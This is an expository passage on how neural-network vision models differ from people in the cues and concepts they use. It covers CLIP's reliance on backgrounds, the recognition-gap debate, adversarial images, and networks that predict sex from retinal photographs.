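This shows that hundreds of millions of captioned pictures bring spurious cues of their own. It doesn't show that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than other models do, because the researchers chose pairs on which a CLIP model failed, just as earlier researchers had chosen tests on which ImageNet networks failed. Larger CLIP models and those trained on more carefully selected data lost less accuracy.

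Scale has therefore reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds without removing it, which is consistent with the results of the background-swap experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Bersch and colleagues. A model's shape bias does not show how much it relies on backgrounds. A model can use outlines to identify every cat image with elephant-skin texture and still need snow in the background to recognise a polar bear.

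## What different cue use shows about concepts

A CLIP model that recognises polar bears on snow but misses many of them on grass has learned something about polar bears. It may have the same concept as people but rely on different evidence, or it may have a different concept that happens to fit most photographs. The captions it was trained on may also not have determined which concept it should learn. The same possibilities apply to any model that agrees with people on ordinary photographs but differs from them on altered ones.

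### Hearts and kidneys

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same creatures and still differ in meaning. The cow rule and the meadow rule agreed only on one set of photographs, and a cow on a beach was enough to separate them. If Quine's biology is right, no animal anywhere separates hearts from kidneys. (It is only roughly right, since insects have hearts of a kind and no true kidneys.)

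Suppose three people go through a zoo and produce identical lists of animals. A heart specialist lists the animals with hearts. A kidney specialist wants to list the animals with kidneys, but listens for a heartbeat because it is easier to detect. An apprentice has seen only some earlier lists, without explanation, and continues the pattern.

If a laboratory then produced an animal with a heart but no kidneys, and everyone knew this, the heart specialist would add it to the list, but the kidney specialist would leave it out because the heartbeat was only evidence of kidneys. The apprentice could do either, and the earlier lists wouldn't make either choice a mistake.

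A network could sort images differently from people for any of three reasons. If it has a different concept, it should keep disagreeing with people even when the evidence they use is plainly available to it. If it has the same concept but uses different evidence, it should disagree less once it gets the evidence people have, and it should stop relying on its usual cue when better evidence contradicts it. If the labels didn't settle which concept to learn, networks that learned them equally well should disagree on new pictures, and a few more labelled examples should make them agree.

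The interpretation about labels can be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns how the learner was taught, not what it learned. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by location had learned a different rule from the one people use, and its training pictures fit both rules.

Sorting by shape and sorting by texture give the same answer for an ordinary cat, but different answers for a cat with elephant skin. A network that labels this image "elephant" may sort by texture, or it may sort by shape and fail to detect the cat's shape. In the original images, the textured background may have kept ResNet-50 from finding the outline at all. Metamers are better evidence that a network's concepts differ in content from people's, because the network responds to them as it does to a photograph, while people often can't recognise them.

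### Competence and performance

Linguists and developmental psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. For example, a person who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines and asks when differences in behaviour between people and machines reflect deep differences in capacity and when they are superficial.

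People and vision models can differ superficially because of the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that some changes that make a network call a panda a gibbon are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Someone who still sees a panda has not necessarily applied a better concept of a panda, since the change never reached their eyes.

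A defender of networks could also overuse the distinction by attributing every failure to performance. The claim becomes testable if the defender names the limitation and removes it. Wolff and colleagues did this by blurring CLIP's test pictures to match what people see in a fifth of a second. CLIP's errors became more like people's but still differed from them.

Retraining a network's last layer is a more doubtful case, because it can teach the network a rule it didn't know before the test. When Cutler and colleagues retrained the last layer of their vision transformer, they uncovered information it already had, but they also taught it a new way of using that information.

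Critics can also set the human standard too high. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". An example would be claiming that a network lacks the concept of a fire hydrant because it relies on the street to recognise one, when people also rely on the street if the hydrant is small.

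### The recognition gap

In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues reported what looked like a deep difference. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of the viewers could no longer name the object. People's success tended to collapse at a single step:

recognition gap = share who name the smallest recognisable crop − share who name the next crop down

If 90% of people can name the object in one crop and 20% can name it in a slightly smaller one, the recognition gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer-vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked and that are critical for recognition.

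However, people's answers had determined the crops, so each one was at the point where people begin to fail, and there was no reason for a model to fail at the same point. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with a BagNet in place of the people. They shrank each picture until the network's probability for the correct label fell below 0.5. On these crops the network's gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, for example, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

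This doesn't make the network more sensitive than people. The human figure is the share of viewers who recognize a crop, and those viewers have different limits, while the network's figure is the confidence of a single system, which can change more abruptly. But the original contrast between people and networks came largely from whether people or a machine had chosen the crops. Another team had already found that people show only a small gap on machine-selected crops. By Ullman's reasoning, that small gap would mean people lack something critical for recognition, which is absurd. People and networks do still need different fragments to recognize an object, but this difference in evidence doesn't settle whether they have different concepts.

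Funke and colleagues also describe a case in which high accuracy made a model seem more similar to people than it was. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell pictures that contained a closed outline from pictures that contained only open lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people, which suggested that it had learned the concept of a closed figure. Without further training, it also coped with curved outlines and with different distracting lines. But it did little better than guessing when the lines had a different width or colour, whereas people were as good with white lines as with black ones.

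A BagNet, which can't follow a line across the picture, reached almost 90% on the task. All the distracting lines had long segments, so a short segment with a loose end was enough to identify an open outline. ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on this cue, because it did well on a variant of the task where the BagNet failed. The researchers had found one rule that fitted the labels without using closure and had good evidence that ResNet-50 was using a different one, but they didn't know what it was.

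### The dispute over models of human vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that a similar mistake underlies the claim that neural networks are the best models of human object recognition. The claim rests on networks' accuracy and on how well they predict people's errors and brain responses. In most of this work, the pictures vary in many ways at once, and each network gets a single score for its predictions.

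Suppose a person goes by shape, a network goes by texture, and the two cues agree in 95 of 100 pictures. The network will predict 95% of the person's answers even though they use different cues. A researcher can detect this difference only by changing one property while keeping the others fixed. Bowers and colleagues criticize Brain-Score for discarding such comparisons. It includes the 17 sets of altered pictures from Geirhos and colleagues but averages the results across them, which hides the effect of, for example, replacing photographs with line drawings. Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks "account for almost no results from psychological research".

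The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a controlled comparison between a network and people. The network did as well as people until the experimenters kept an object's parts but changed how they were arranged, for example by moving the top part to the bottom. People then classified the object differently, but the network did not. The post also quotes a complaint that peer review rewards researchers for finding similarities between networks and people, which would explain why such tests are rare.

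Some replies accept much of the evidence but dispute the explanation. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) blame the training data and the loss rather than the networks' architecture, which they take Bowers and colleagues to blame. Their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people taught a network by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify the object. People marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. A vision transformer relied on the grass around a hare, while people marked the hare's head almost exclusively. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their maps of important regions began to agree less with people's.

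When the researchers added the ClickMe maps to the training, the networks' maps agreed much better with people's. This fits the view that the labels left the concept open, since the label "hare" doesn't specify which part of the picture is the hare, and the maps do. But a network and a person could both rely on the hare's head while using different cues, such as its fur and its outline. The training also rewarded the networks for the same agreement that the researchers then measured.

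Other replies defend the use of networks more broadly. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value them as a general framework that can represent the whole range of human cognition as well as individual effects. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argues that a successful model must explain both controlled experiments and ordinary observations.

Bowers and colleagues' point about method is hard to rebut. When two cues agree in every test picture, correct predictions cannot show which cue a network uses, however many there are. Their conclusion about networks is more dated, because one of the two ViT-B/16 models classified most of the animal anagram pairs correctly, and the anagrams are a controlled test of the arrangement of parts.

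### What people can see in adversarial images

If people can detect the patterns that networks respond to, people and networks may differ more in which evidence they favour than in what they can perceive. Zhou and Firestone tested this with 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants chose the network's label more often than expected by chance. The result was about the same when the question was simply "What is this?"

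That 88% is the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched. A person who guesses among 48 labels will match the network about once in 48 pictures, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that even blindfolded participants would have scored 45% on this measure. The actual participants agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures on average, which is five times the chance rate, but nobody agreed on as many as half. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like a chainlink fence.

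Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels people could choose from. AlexNet had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano". That is a sensible guess if the alternatives are random, but a lighter, a missile or a table lamp could also produce an orange curve. On ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 50% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were plausible; guessing would give 25%. The network had given its own label a probability above 99% with all of ImageNet's other labels available. People could evidently see the orange curve but treated it as a hint that fits many things, whereas for the network it was decisive.

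Zhou and Firestone offer another explanation for why the labels seem so strange. People distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A standard classifier can't express this difference, because it has to divide its probability among the labels on its list. "Elephant" for a cat with elephant skin might therefore mean only that this label fits best. The forced choice doesn't explain AlexNet's confidence, though, because the network could have spread its probability over many labels.

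These patterns are easy to see, while many adversarial changes are faint. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that such changes to photographs can affect people's perception as well as a network's. This shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these changes, but it doesn't mean that people see a clock when a network labels an altered elephant "clock".

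### Artefacts and real properties

A pattern that predicts a category but that people overlook could be a real property of the objects or an artefact of the way an instrument records or processes them. Buckner examined this distinction in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Predictive success doesn't separate the two, since lens flare is an artefact and still predicts quite well that a bright light was shining into the camera. The training-set experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that the faint patterns in adversarial images also predict categories in ordinary photographs, but not whether those patterns are properties of the dogs and cats or artefacts of the photographs.

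In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and other traits from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known that a retinal photograph showed it.

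The pneumonia networks are a reason to suspect a shortcut here. Poplin and colleagues combined a collection of pictures from British volunteers with one from American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease. The network's AUC was 0.97 within each collection, so it can't have succeeded just by recognising which collection a picture came from. But it was trained on pictures from both, so it could still have used some peculiarity of the clinics or their patients.

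Pictures from other sources are a better test. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that another network, trained only on the British collection, identified sex with 86.5% accuracy on that collection and 78.6% on outside data. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) obtained an AUC of 0.80 with a varied group of hospital patients. Some, but not most, of the success therefore seems to depend on the source of the pictures.

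None of these figures shows what the networks detected. Poplin and colleagues' maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, while the maps for the network trained on the British collection highlighted the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Even if the maps agreed, they would show only where the cue is.

### Teaching the cue to eye doctors

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a network to generate hypotheses. They trained a VGG network to classify sex from 3,306 retinal photographs, leaving out diseased eyes so that it could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. They then studied maps of the regions it used and pictures that a program had altered to push its classification toward male or female. In the "male" versions, the blood vessels and the optic disc stood out more.

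From these impressions they wrote down 14 specific claims, such as that male eyes have more branching vessels. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The differences are small. Male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, with a spread of about 55 within each sex.

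Finally, they taught the differences to 26 eye doctors in about 15 minutes, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs. The task was to pick the male eye from a pair. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time before the training, no better than guessing, and 65.9% afterwards. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The doctors had not learned the cue from years of looking at retinas, and that experience did not help them learn it in the training.

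People picked the male eye from a pair 66% of the time, which is comparable to an AUC of 0.66. This is close to the performance of Delavari and colleagues' own network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of test pictures. It is not close to the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' network, which was trained on several hundred times as many pictures. No one can yet describe most of what the best networks detect in a way that could be taught.

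The five differences count as a discovery because anyone can now check them without the network, for example by counting vessel branches in new eyes. Separate measurements also make it less surprising that retinas differ by sex. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found that the central retina is thinner in women, even after adjusting for eye length. The traces that let a network predict beer and refried bean consumption from knee X-rays may also be real, but they don't show how diet affects a knee, and their link to diet could vanish in another population.

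In their retinal work, Delavari and colleagues showed that the differences exist and that people can use them, but not that their network used them. To show that, they would have had to edit the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's output changed.

### What a unit that responds to cats represents

The doctors kept the same concepts of male and female when they learned to use vessels as new evidence. A doctor who reads in a patient's record that she is a woman will drop a conflicting judgment based on the photograph, as the kidney specialist did with the heartbeat. The network has no access to the record, and its "male" output depends on whatever pattern in the photograph went with that label in training. Nothing in the network represents that pattern as evidence for some further fact.

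This matters for anyone who tries to infer what a network knows from its internal responses. Suppose one unit responds strongly to 97 of the 100 cats in a set of 1,000 photographs, and to five other pictures. About 95% of its strong responses are to cats. A unit that responds to cats, to short fur near pointed ears, or to a certain kind of face could have this record, so the record alone doesn't justify calling it a cat unit. More ordinary photographs would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't show which of these features the unit responds to.

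Fitting a simple readout to many units at once has the same problem. For example, Kauffmann and colleagues' readout for kinds of truck relied partly on a logo. Changing a unit's response and watching the output can show that the network uses the unit, but not which property of cats the unit responds to.

To find out which properties a unit responds to, researchers need pictures that have some of the candidate properties but not others, such as pictures of a hairless cat, a fox, a cat seen from behind or a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Each result would rule out some of the remaining descriptions of the unit. Even a unit whose responses matched people's judgments on all of these pictures would match only the part of the human concept that concerns how cats look. People also believe that a cat with a skunk's stripe dyed down its back is still a cat, and a classifier given only the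 picture cannot take the dye into account.
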